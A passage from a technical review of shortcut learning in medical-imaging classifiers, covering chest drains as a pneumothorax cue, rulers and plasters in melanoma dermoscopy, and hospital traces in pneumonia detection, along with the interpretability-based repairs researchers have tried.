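A program that detected drains perfectly but used no information about the lungs would therefore score (1 + 0.749 − 0.127) ÷ 2 = 0.81. The algorithm trained on public data scored 0.73 on the same images.

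### A gap between men and women

The drain shortcut can also show up as a performance gap between groups of patients. Earlier studies found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women even after training on equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) traced much of this gap to drains. They clustered images by a network's activations and compared the clusters where its predictions were best and worst. The proportion of images with drains differed between these clusters, so the researchers suspected that the network relied on drains.

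In CheXpert, about 50% of both men and women with pneumothorax had a drain. Among labelled patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had one, compared with 14.7% of the women. The network gave higher scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, so this difference would produce more false alarms among men. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap in AUC was no longer statistically significant (p > 0.1, compared with p < 0.001 before). The gap may not have disappeared entirely, and the clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. But the higher scores among patients without pneumothorax are good evidence that the network relies on drains, because those images contain no pneumothorax that could have raised the scores instead.

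Using the same method, the researchers found that ECG wires were a previously unreported cue for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. They examined 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients with atelectasis, ECG wires appeared in 99% of the well-predicted images and 50% of the badly predicted ones. Among patients without it, the wires appeared in 10% of the well-predicted images and 95% of the badly predicted ones.

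### Systems that depend less on drains

Rueckel and colleagues reduced their network's dependence on chest drains by training it to locate the collapsed region as well as to classify the image. Annotators outlined this region in training images with pneumothorax. The final version trained on 75,067 images, with outlines for all 3,993 pneumothorax cases, while the earlier version had trained on 112,120 images, with outlines for only 47% of its cases.

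| Version | AUC, cases with drains | AUC, cases without drains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, partly outlined | 0.767 | 0.601 | 0.166 |
| Final, fully outlined | 0.892 | 0.831 | 0.061 |

The most demanding comparison is between pneumothorax cases without drains and patients with drains but no pneumothorax, because a classifier that relies on drains will rank them the wrong way round. The earlier version did no better than chance on this comparison. The final version did significantly better when the pneumothorax was larger than 1 cm, but it still depended on drains to some extent. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the final version also trained on images from several additional clinical sites, including a small number from the test hospital. Annotators mark the disease instead of the cue, so Rueckel and colleagues expect outlines to help against cues that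 nobody has identified.

Another option is to exclude images with drains from the data, as *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did, with AUCs above 0.94. A network trained this way cannot learn to associate drains with pneumothorax, but its test results don't show how well it would perform on patients who have a drain.

The clearest counter-evidence comes from a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including drains, which Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* Three specialist radiologists established the correct diagnoses for 2,557 examinations. For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without drains, 65 of whom had the condition. The researchers suggest that separate labels for drains and other findings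 taught the system to tell them apart from pneumothorax. The AUC dropped most, to 0.968, for patients who were not upright. This was the only subgroup tested without its own training label, although a pneumothorax is also harder to see in these patients.

The system can evidently find a pneumothorax without the help of a drain, which is what matters most for undiagnosed patients. The test is weaker evidence about false alarms. Seah and colleagues calculated each subgroup's AUC using only patients in that subgroup, so the figure of 0.986 would not change if the system raised its score for every image with a drain. The overall AUC would barely change either. By the study's counts, only about 3% of case-control pairs match a case without a drain to a control with one, so ranking half of them wrongly would lower the overall AUC by 1.5 points. Nine of the 11 authors worked for the vendor or were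 on secondment to it, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

The same caution applies to recent tests of vision-language encoders. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect pneumothorax from the frozen encoder of MedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for medical images. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. The probe could still be adding a large bonus to the score of every image with a drain, because a bonus shared by the whole group wouldn't change that group's AUC. They also placed probes at 16 earlier points in the encoder. From the 13th onwards, the probes' confidence differed between the groups, which Pedersen and colleagues take as a sign that the network processes localised cues late. That would agree with what Joseph and colleagues found for blond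 hair, but the probes were detecting pneumothorax rather than drains, so signs of the disease itself may have caused the change. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) had already found that six CLIP-type models performed better on X-rays with drains.

### How reliable the drain labels are

These comparisons depend on knowing which images contain a drain, and the labels are imperfect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set. If they compared cases with and without drains against the same controls, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the AUCs for the two groups, or 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but they reported 0.87. A share of about 60% would fit better. Other researchers' labels for the same collection also imply lower shares, 63% in the test set of Pedersen and colleagues and between 43%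 and 50% in the sample that Olesen and colleagues used.

Drain labels are scarcer for patients without pneumothorax, so researchers often generate them with a drain detector. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH-CXR14 images with generated labels, and three marked "no drain" did show a drain. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes put patients in the wrong group, which matters when a test has only a few dozen patients per group.

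### From a dictionary to a repaired classifier

Fel and colleagues used a dictionary to look for the drain shortcut and then trained a classifier not to depend on it. They chose 1,152 training images from CheXpert, one per patient, so that drain and disease always occurred together. Half of the images (576) showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither. The validation and test sets each had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. The drain labels came from a detector.

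The encoder was RAD-DINO, a vision transformer trained on chest X-rays without diagnostic labels. According to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), it divides a 518-pixel image into 1,369 patches. It probably encodes drains well, because *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports strong performance on tasks involving lines and tubes and suggests that the encoder's training favours features that follow long, thin structures. Fel and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, averaged its output over all patches into a vector *z* of 768 numbers per image, and trained only a linear classifier, *s* = *w* · *z* + *b*. Averaging may make a small pneumothorax hard to detect, because its signs appear in only a few of the 1,369 patches.

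Next, they trained a top-K sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, 64 of them active per patch, on the patch activations. For every image, they recorded each feature's highest activation in any patch. They then kept the 120 features that best separated images with a collapsed lung from images without one. They did not need drain labels for this, because the disease and drain labels are identical in the training images. But this also meant they could not use the ranking to tell features for drains from features for collapsed lungs.

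Fel and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to make that distinction. For each of the 120 features, the model received the five training images that activated the feature most, with the active patches highlighted, and returned a short description and a score from 0 to 10. They ran this procedure with two prompts. The "tube agent" judged whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and the "spurious agent" judged whether it marked anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. They kept features that scored at least 8 and, for the tube agent, were also in the drain or tube category. This left 24 features from the tube agent and 38 from the spurious agent, with 18 in common.

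Both agents selected feature 216, which they described as a drain crossing the lung at an angle. The spurious agent also selected features for ECG leads near the shoulders, text at the top of the image and black padding along the bottom edge.

Fel and colleagues used these features to sort another 600 X-rays, half with pneumothorax and half without, rather than switching the features off. They scored each image by averaging the standardised peak activations of the selected features. Among the 300 images with pneumothorax, they counted the 120 with the highest scores as having the suspected cue and the 120 with the lowest scores as lacking it. Doing the same for the other 300 images gave 240 pairs in total. The two images in each pair had the same diagnosis but different amounts of the suspected cue.

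For each pair *i*, the difference in activations is *d<sub>i</sub>* = *z<sub>i</sub>*⁺ − *z<sub>i</sub>*⁻. The average difference, scaled to length one, gives the main direction *v*₁. Further directions *v*₂ to *v<sub>r</sub>* come from a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the differences vary most around their average. All *r* directions are at right angles to one another and together span a subspace. Training then penalises the classifier's dependence on that subspace. For a linear classifier, the gradient version of the penalty amounts to

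total loss = task loss + *λ* Σ<sub>k</sub> (*w* · *v<sub>k</sub>*)²

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training data balanced across disease and drains. Erasing a direction calculated from drain labels closed most of this gap, as did penalising dependence on it. The subspaces built from the agents' features matched or exceeded the accuracy from balanced training in several cases.

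The dictionary helped to find the cue, but the main direction used to remove it came from an average of activations, as in the same team's Waterbirds experiment with DINOv2. The experiment does not show whether zeroing the 24 or 38 features would have worked. Since the classifier uses the average over patches, a simple test would be to subtract the features' contributions from every patch and run the classifier again.

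### Why several directions worked better than one

Eight-direction subspaces worked better than a single direction, both for the agents' pairs and for pairs based on drain labels. Fel and colleagues suggest that drains may not all move the activation in the same way, because they vary in side, position and course. They also suggest that the selected features may cover several cues, such as drains, ECG leads and image borders.

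Penalising a single direction can fail when drains affect the activation in different ways. Suppose that a drain on the left moves the activation by (1, 1), a drain on the right moves it by (1, −1), and both are equally common. The average direction is (1, 0). A classifier with *w* = (0, 1) incurs no penalty, because *w* · (1, 0) = 0. But a left drain still raises its score by 1 and a right drain lowers it by 1, so the score of every patient with a drain is wrong even though the average effect is zero. Also penalising the direction (0, 1) removes both effects.

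The results with labelled pairs support this explanation, since those pairs differ systematically in drains but not in the agents' other cues. But the evidence is weaker than in the Waterbirds experiment, where both pictures in a pair showed the same bird. Here each pair shows two different patients, who also differ in build, posture and other diseases. The seven additional directions may capture ordinary variation between patients, and a classifier with 768 weights and only 1,152 training images could benefit from ignoring such variation whatever its source. Fel and colleagues could test this by pairing patients with the same diagnosis and drain status, building a subspace of the same size from those pairs and checking whether it helps as much.

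The presence of several shortcut cues could also explain how a repaired classifier might beat balanced training. Balancing the data breaks the link between pneumothorax and drains, but ECG leads or text may still be more common among patients with the disease. A penalty that also covers those cues would remove the classifier's dependence on them, which balancing leaves in place. However, penalizing more directions increases the risk of removing part of the disease signal, for instance if patients with drains tend to have a smaller remaining pneumothorax.

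### How autonomous the discovery was

Fel and colleagues present the procedure as identifying shortcuts without defining them in advance. The two prompts fit this description to different degrees. The tube agent's prompt states that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a drain, and it lists drains first among the spurious cues. This prompt therefore tests whether a language model can recognise features for a known shortcut, not whether it can discover one.

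The spurious agent's prompt never mentions drains, but it gives a strong hint. It states that spurious cues can be anything outside the pneumothorax itself, and its first example is "medical devices or hardware", which includes drains. The other examples are borders, text and positioning. The language model may also have drawn on papers in its training data, since researchers had been writing about drains as a shortcut for pneumothorax for seven years. Still, the agent sorted the features by what they showed, without a person looking at each one, and it selected other plausible cues as well.

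Drain labels also entered the procedure outside the prompts.

| Step | Information about drains |
|---|---|
| Choosing 120 candidate features | None beyond the disease label, which matches the drain label exactly |
| Scoring the features | Named in the tube agent's prompt; covered by "medical devices" in the other |
| Building image pairs | The 600 images contained equal numbers for each combination of disease and drain |
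| Choosing the number of directions and other settings | Worst-group accuracy on validation patients with drain labels |

The 600 images matter because half of them were counterexamples to the shortcut: 150 showed a pneumothorax without a drain, and 150 showed a drain without a pneumothorax. The agent did not see the drain labels, but someone had used them to assemble the collection. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. Sorting those images within each diagnosis would only have separated more visible drains from less visible ones, or patients with other devices from patients without them, so the resulting pairs would probably have given a poorer estimate of the drain direction.

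The two agents' eight-direction subspaces contained almost all of the direction calculated from drain labels. Their projections were 0.982 and 0.983, where 1 would mean complete coverage. The expected value for a random subspace of the same size is about √(8/768) = 0.10. The agents therefore identified the right cue, at least on a collection with many counterexamples. Both calculations used the same 600 images, so the agreement may be somewhat lower on new ones.

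A user facing an unknown shortcut would have no balanced collection and no validation groups labelled for it. An experiment could simulate this by hiding the drain labels until the final test, drawing the image pairs from an ordinary hospital archive and choosing the settings by a rule fixed in advance. Replacing the drain with a cue that is not a device and does not appear in the medical literature would also show how much the prompt and the model's prior knowledge had helped.

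### What 25 patients per group can show

With 25 test patients in each group, one patient is worth 4 percentage points. The balanced reference of 56.0% corresponds to 14 correct answers out of 25, and its standard error is

√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points. Fel and colleagues averaged three training runs, but this does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few patients. A method that scores 60% is one patient ahead of the reference. To detect a difference of 4 points with reasonable confidence, a test would need roughly 1,200 patients per group if the two classifiers made independent errors, or fewer if they tended to make the same ones.

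The improvement over ordinary training, from 33.3% to 56.0%, is more convincing. It amounts to between five and six more correct answers, and several methods showed a similar gain. The claim that some runs exceeded balanced training is much weaker, especially since it concerns only the best of several penalties and two agents.

Taking the worst of four groups adds a bias in the other direction. If a classifier were truly 66% accurate in every group, chance differences between groups of 25 would lower the worst measured accuracy to about 56% on average. The classifiers may therefore be somewhat better than their scores suggest. Even so, guessing would be right half the time, and the reference classifier, trained on balanced data, does not do much better. Matching it does not make this classifier useful for diagnosis.

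A copy of the encoder's documentation, AlphaNeural's *rad dino*, lists 223,648 CheXpert images among its training data, nearly the whole collection. If that is correct, the encoder probably trained on the test images, though not their diagnoses, which may also have given it an advantage that it would lack at a new hospital.

### Correcting the scores instead

A rival remedy leaves the encoder and the classifier as they are and corrects only the final score. Kina and Petersen (2026) start from the observation, in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, that a classifier learns how common the disease is among patients with and without drains. If 75% of training patients with drains have a pneumothorax and 25% of those without, a classifier that has learned nothing else will score them 0.75 and 0.25. The correction converts each score *r* to odds and replaces the disease rate *π<sub>g</sub>*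 of the patient's group with a common rate *π*\*:

new odds = *r*/(1 − *r*) × [*π*\*/(1 − *π*\*)] ÷ [*π<sub>g</sub>*/(1 − *π<sub>g</sub>*)]

With a common rate of 50%, both scores become 0.5, and only evidence beyond the presence of a drain can separate the patients.

Kina and Petersen estimated a correction of this kind from validation images and tested it on CheXpert, using training data in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had drains. The correction raised an ordinary network's AUC for telling cases without drains from controls with drains from 0.23 to 0.73. It lowered the AUC for telling cases with drains from controls without drains, where the drain points to the right answer, from 0.995 to 0.73. The network therefore already contained information about the disease, but the drain had outweighed it.

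The correction also worked on frozen encoders, though it seems to have gone too far. With MedImageInsight, a general medical encoder, the score on the harder comparison rose from 0.64 to 0.90 while the score on the easier one fell from 0.90 to 0.73, so a drain now appeared to count against the diagnosis. The test set had 100 images, and the detector that supplied the drain labels had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 images. Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions, which reduces labelling errors but may favour conspicuous drains.

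Unlike the penalty, the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Fel and colleagues' classifier, once trained, needs only the image. The correction also requires counterexamples, which the penalty does not. Without them, the disease rate is 100% with a drain and 0% without, so the odds are infinite in one group and zero in the other, and the formula cannot be used.

Neither study tested a model that writes reports. MAIRA-2 generates chest X-ray reports from the patch activations of RAD-DINO, its image encoder. Fel and colleagues changed only the weights of a separate linear classifier, so a report-writing model that uses the same encoder would still receive all the information about drains. The model needs that information because a radiology report should mention a drain and describe its position. A repair would have to stop the drain from influencing the statement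 about pneumothorax without changing the statement about the drain.

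## Rulers, ink and plasters in photographs of skin lesions

Many shortcuts in skin photographs are things that someone placed beside the lesion, such as a ruler, an ink mark or a plaster, unlike a chest drain, which is part of a patient's treatment. Doctors examine suspicious moles with dermoscopy, which photographs the skin through a lighted magnifying lens. Classifiers use these photographs to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions. Many public images come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Rulers, ink marks and plasters are easy to see, and researchers can add them to a picture or remove them, so their effect on the diagnosis is well documented. Audits of the classifiers' internal components have so far dealt mainly with single neurons and concept directions, not with features from sparse autoencoders.

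### What the objects do to a diagnosis

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether surgical ink affects a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Researchers ran it on photographs of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, taken with and without marks from a violet skin marker. The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 and lowered specificity, the share of harmless moles classified correctly, from 84.1% to 45.8%. Cropping the marked photographs to the lesion reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than in the unmarked photographs, so other things around the lesion may also have misled the classifier.

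Rulers can do even more damage. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to pictures of 130 lesions. Four of the six lowered a commercial classifier's specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier called every harmless mole a melanoma. But only two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC. The others probably raised the scores of moles and melanomas by similar amounts, which preserves their ranking but pushes harmless moles over the decision threshold.

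Coloured patches have the opposite effect. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign ISIC images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. Including patched images in the test set also raised the classifier's measured specificity, which was 75.0% with them and 53.7% without, although these images may also show lesions that are easier to recognise as benign.

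Nauta and colleagues filled the empty group by pasting patches into 361 malignant test images. They also used inpainting to replace the patches in benign images with artificial skin. They then removed every patch from a training set in the same way and retrained the classifier on it.

| Test images | Correct, original classifier | Correct, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
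| The same, patch painted out | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Retraining almost eliminated the first problem but not the second. Pasting patches onto images had far more effect than filling the same areas with artificial skin, so the patches did more than hide useful skin. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier reacts unpredictably to patches because its training images contained none. This is likely, because they froze the feature layers of a network trained on ordinary photographs and adapted only the classification layers. Nothing in the new data could therefore penalise a response to coloured ovals. Salman and colleagues' frozen encoder stayed sensitive to their yellow square for the same reason.

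### How SemanticLens names a component

These tests show that a classifier relies on an object, but not which of the classifier's components carry the cue. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) look for these components by describing each neuron of the classifier by a position in the embedding space of a second, CLIP-type model. The same procedure works for dictionary features, though their experiments use neurons.

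For each neuron *k*, the method collects the images that activate it most and crops each one to the region that matters for the neuron. On ImageNet, 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable result. The auditing model *F* embeds the crops, and their average represents the neuron:

*ϑ<sub>k</sub>* = mean of *F*(*x*) over the crops *x* of neuron *k*

A user can then search the network by typing a word. With *t* as the embedding of the word and *t*₀ as the embedding of an empty text, a neuron's alignment with the word is

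*a<sub>k</sub>*(*t*) = cos(*ϑ<sub>k</sub>*, *t*) − cos(*ϑ<sub>k</sub>*, *t*₀)

Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that a neuron would have with any text. For an audit, the user writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious concepts. A neuron's score for each list is its highest alignment with any concept on it, so a neuron can match one list, both or neither. A separate attribution method estimates how much each neuron contributes to each class.

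### Comparing a melanoma classifier with the dermatologists' criteria

Dreyer and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on skin lesions to audit a VGG-16 network, an older convolutional design, that separates melanoma from other lesions. Their valid concepts followed the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to judge a mole by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. For each letter they wrote phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", a bluish haze that can indicate melanoma. Their six spurious concepts, taken from earlier publications, were hairs, plasters, reddish skin, rulers, dark image corners and skin markings.

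The network had learned some of the clinical signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and a regular border for benign lesions. But neuron 403 responded to scale bars, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 272 to red skin. Attribution showed that red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while scale bars counted slightly more towards melanoma. The tests on whole images found effects in the same directions.

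Dreyer and colleagues then tried two repairs. In the first, they switched off the 40 of the layer's 512 neurons that they had labelled as spurious. In the second, they removed training images with the artefacts, pasted artificial artefacts onto random images and retrained the network. Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on clean images, for melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%. Switching off neurons barely reduced the network's sensitivity to rulers, plasters or a red tint added to test images, whereas retraining reduced it substantially. Unlike Nauta and colleagues, they showed the network artefacts that had no link to the diagnosis, so relying on them would lead to more errors during training.

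One likely reason for the failure of pruning is that the most activating images describe only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour. A neuron that responds most strongly to dark lesions may also respond a little to rulers. The class score is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, so adding a ruler changes it by

*Δs* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>Δa<sub>k</sub>*

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is a neuron's weight and *Δa<sub>k</sub>* the change in its activation. Suppose that a ruler adds 0.05 to the score through each of the 40 labelled neurons and 0.01 through each of the other 472. The total is 2.00 + 4.72 = 6.72, and pruning removes only 30% of it, although every label is correct. Dictionary features might collect more of the cue in one place, as they did for blond hair in the experiments of Joseph and colleagues, but the melanoma audit did not test this.

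After pruning, the red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, so it must have pushed predictions towards melanoma. The red-skin neurons had counted towards "other", so pruning them could not have prevented this. Because an artificial tint colours the lesion as well as the surrounding skin, it may act through neurons that respond to the lesion itself. The test images therefore probably did not reproduce the cue that the audit had found.

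### Finding the affected images and correcting the model

Concept directions do not assume that one neuron stands for one cue. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and others, 2023) used a cycle of finding a shortcut, representing it inside the model, correcting the model and testing again. This showed that classifiers trained on ISIC used plasters, rulers and skin markers. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and others, 2025) extended the cycle with ways to find and mark the affected images, which would otherwise require extensive manual labelling.

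Pahde and colleagues searched for shortcuts without starting from a list of cues. For each melanoma image, they calculated how much every neuron in a layer contributed to the prediction. They then grouped images in which similar neurons contributed, or neurons that contributed in similar images, and looked for groups that stood apart. In a ResNet50, another convolutional network, this revealed rulers, white hair, a bluish tint and a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, that the researchers had added to some melanoma images. Grouping ordinary heat maps found the circle, which is always in the same place, but left the images with rulers scattered.

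A few affected images are enough to begin the next step. The researchers fit a linear probe that separates these images from others, and use its direction *h* to give every image *x* in the archive a score:

*s*(*x*) = *h* · *a*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the image's activation. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects their labels and fits the direction again. This generally found affected images better than the best single neuron did, though the result depended on the layer. Of the images labelled as free of rulers, those with the highest scores did contain one. The method can thus repair the group labels on which worst-group accuracy depends. A direction fitted in this way is less suitable for removing the cue, for the reasons that made Fel and colleagues prefer a difference of means, but here it only has to rank images.

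The direction can also show where the object is. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of *h* and tracing the result back to the pixels gives a heat map, which software can turn into a mask. For the black circle, the masks covered only the border, because the models responded to the edge rather than the dark area. Corrections that work on pixels use masks, as with the penalty in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), which discourages a classifier from using marked regions.

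Pahde and colleagues compared corrections inside the network, namely a penalty on the gradient along the direction and two forms of projection. Plain projection removes the direction from every image. Reactive projection removes it only from images that appear to contain the artefact, so the others don't lose disease signal as in the chest-drain example. All the corrections improved accuracy on images with the artefact inserted. But even after reactive projection, the melanoma classifier's accuracy fell from 87% on clean images to 60% once the researchers added the black circle. The circle may cause some of that drop by hiding skin.

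The same correction looked much better on TCAV, the share of predictions that would rise after a small step along the artefact's direction. The corrected model scored within 0.07 of 0.5, which counts as neutral. But TCAV doesn't measure the size of each effect, and it tests only one direction, while a real black circle can change the activation along many directions. Inserting the object and counting errors is therefore a more reliable test.

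Cleaning the image is a simpler alternative to editing the network, as it is with written text. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes a network that outlines hairs and ruler marks in ISIC images, so software could find many of these objects before the images reach the classifier.

### When the auditing model has the same blind spot

SemanticLens depends on the auditing model to identify what the crops have in common. For melanoma, that model was trained on skin lesions. Its training covers terms such as "blue-white veil", but its images may contain the same correlations as the classifier's training images. Fel and colleagues take a related risk by using a language model to score X-ray features.

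Suppose the text "irregular border" has the direction (1, 0) in the auditing model's space and "ruler" has the direction (0, 1). A model without the shortcut would place a crop of a ruler at (0, 1), and the neuron that responds to rulers would get the label "ruler". If rulers mostly accompanied melanomas in the auditing model's training data, the model might place the same crop at (0.8, 0.6). The neuron's similarity would then be 0.8 with "irregular border" and 0.6 with "ruler", so it would get the label of a clinical sign even though it detects a shortcut.

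Keeping separate scores for valid and spurious concepts gives some protection, because this neuron would still score 0.6 for "ruler" and a person could notice that it matches both lists. This fails for a cue that nobody has put on the spurious list, since only the clinical match would then appear. An auditor can also miss a cue completely if the captions in its training data describe the lesion and never the ruler, because a ruler may then hardly change the embedding.

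The melanoma audit identified neurons for scale bars, plasters and red skin, so its auditor could recognise those cues. The number of other neurons it missed or misnamed is unknown, and missed neurons could be another reason why pruning achieved so little. Dreyer and colleagues compared their interpretability measures with human judgement in studies with more than 218 participants and found correlations above 0.74. But those studies used everyday ImageNet pictures, so they do not show that the auditor names skin features correctly.

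*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes test sets from Heidelberg that show the same lesions plain, with surgical markings and with rulers. Running the plain and ruler images through the auditing model would show whether a ruler moves the embedding towards "ruler", towards "melanoma" or hardly at all. Running them through the classifier would show which neurons respond to the ruler, even if those neurons have not been named.

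A second auditor with different training data would also help. A general CLIP model probably recognises rulers and plasters well and was probably trained on few dermoscopic images that could link them to a diagnosis, though it may not recognise a blue-white veil. Heat maps are a weaker check. They consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of images from HAM10000, another skin-lesion collection, but *CAMEO* (2026) attributes this result to the heat-map method's strong response to sharp edges.

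### Searching for a known cue or reviewing every component

The melanoma audit found only cues from its own list, all of which other researchers had already reported. An auditor can use text search to check quickly whether a known cue has a neuron and what that neuron does, but the result also depends on the wording. Nauta and colleagues call the coloured ovals colour calibration charts, while Pahde and colleagues call them band-aids, and a search for one term might miss a neuron that the auditor places near the other term.

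Dreyer and colleagues found less expected cues by inspecting neurons that matched none of their prepared labels. In an ImageNet classifier, several such neurons that contributed to the class "ox" responded to an Indian person, palm trees and watermarks. The researchers then generated pictures that contained a person, a palm tree or a cart but no ox. Each cue alone had little effect, but with all three, "ox" was among the model's five highest-scoring classes in more than half of the pictures. A reviewer who tests one component at a time could therefore dismiss each of these cues as harmless.

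| Way of looking | What it found | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for listed cues (Dreyer and colleagues, melanoma) | Scale bars, plasters, red skin | Anything not on the list |
| Inspecting neurons that match no label (Dreyer and colleagues, ImageNet) | Indian person, palm trees, watermarks | Cues that the auditor mistakes for valid signs |
| Looking for unusual neurons or images (Pahde and colleagues, melanoma) | Rulers, white hair, bluish tint, black circle | Cues so common that they no longer look unusual |

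The last weakness affected Pahde and colleagues' own tests. They had added a timestamp to images of diseased bowels, and the model relied on it so heavily that the timestamp did not clearly stand out as an unusual concept. They recommend sorting all of a model's typical strategies for a class, not just the outliers.

A complete review is feasible for a small layer. At 30 crops per neuron, a person would have to look at 15,360 crops for a layer of 512 neurons. The dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained for chest X-rays has 12,288 features, which would require looking at 368,640 crops. People also agree less about things that have no clear category. Researchers annotated 6,000 real and synthetic pictures for *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022). They agreed most about rulers and least about "other", which included gel bubbles, ink, patches,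 light reflections and dust.

Someone who can see every component must still decide which ones are shortcuts. The bluish tint that Pahde and colleagues found was not among the six cues on Dreyer and colleagues' list. It could come from lighting or a camera, but a blue-white veil is also a sign of melanoma. Deciding which explanation is right takes a dermatologist and a test that changes the colour of the surrounding skin but not of the lesion.

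## Traces of hospital, scanner and patient that have no fixed place in the image

Rulers and plasters occupy distinct areas of an image, so software can mask them, paint them out or paste them into other images. The make of a scanner and a hospital's processing software can change contrast, noise and sharpness across the whole image. A patient's age or sex also shows in many places at once. Researchers therefore need other ways to test whether a model relies on these cues.

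### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection but only 20% of the other images. A program that ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861.

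A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained on a single hospital had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own patients, so pooling the data hardly changed how well a network separated sick from healthy patients at either place. The high combined score came from comparisons between patients of different hospitals. In Indiana, which was new to the network, it scored 0.815. This was higher than either single-hospital network (0.756 and 0.725) but well below 0.931. The Indiana estimates are rough because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

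Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets to test whether the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
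| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the networks did on the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did in Indiana. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. Part of the drop in Indiana may instead have occurred because nearly all the sick patients in the most uneven training sets came from one hospital, so the networks learned to recognize pneumonia almost entirely from that hospital's images.

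A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that mark the patient's side were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. Its last convolutional layer divides the image into 49 cells, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. That average overstates how widely the trace is spread, because each cell in such a late layer depends on a large part of the image, so one token can influence many cells.

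Masking avoids that problem by removing part of the image before the network processes it. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020), Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs. Networks trained on what remained got results similar to those other researchers had reported for complete images. In *Mask of Truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues masked the lungs in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. Networks trained on the masked images still recognised diseases better than chance with every kind of mask tested. Networks trained on complete images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

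But masked images can contain real evidence of disease. An enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, and a mask that follows the lungs' outline may reveal their size and shape. The COVID-19 result is therefore the clearer sign of a shortcut, because COVID-19 appears mainly in the part of the image that Maguolo and Nanni removed.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Zech and colleagues could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 portable X-rays, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they reviewed the images by hand after the experiment.

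### Camera and compression traces in general encoders

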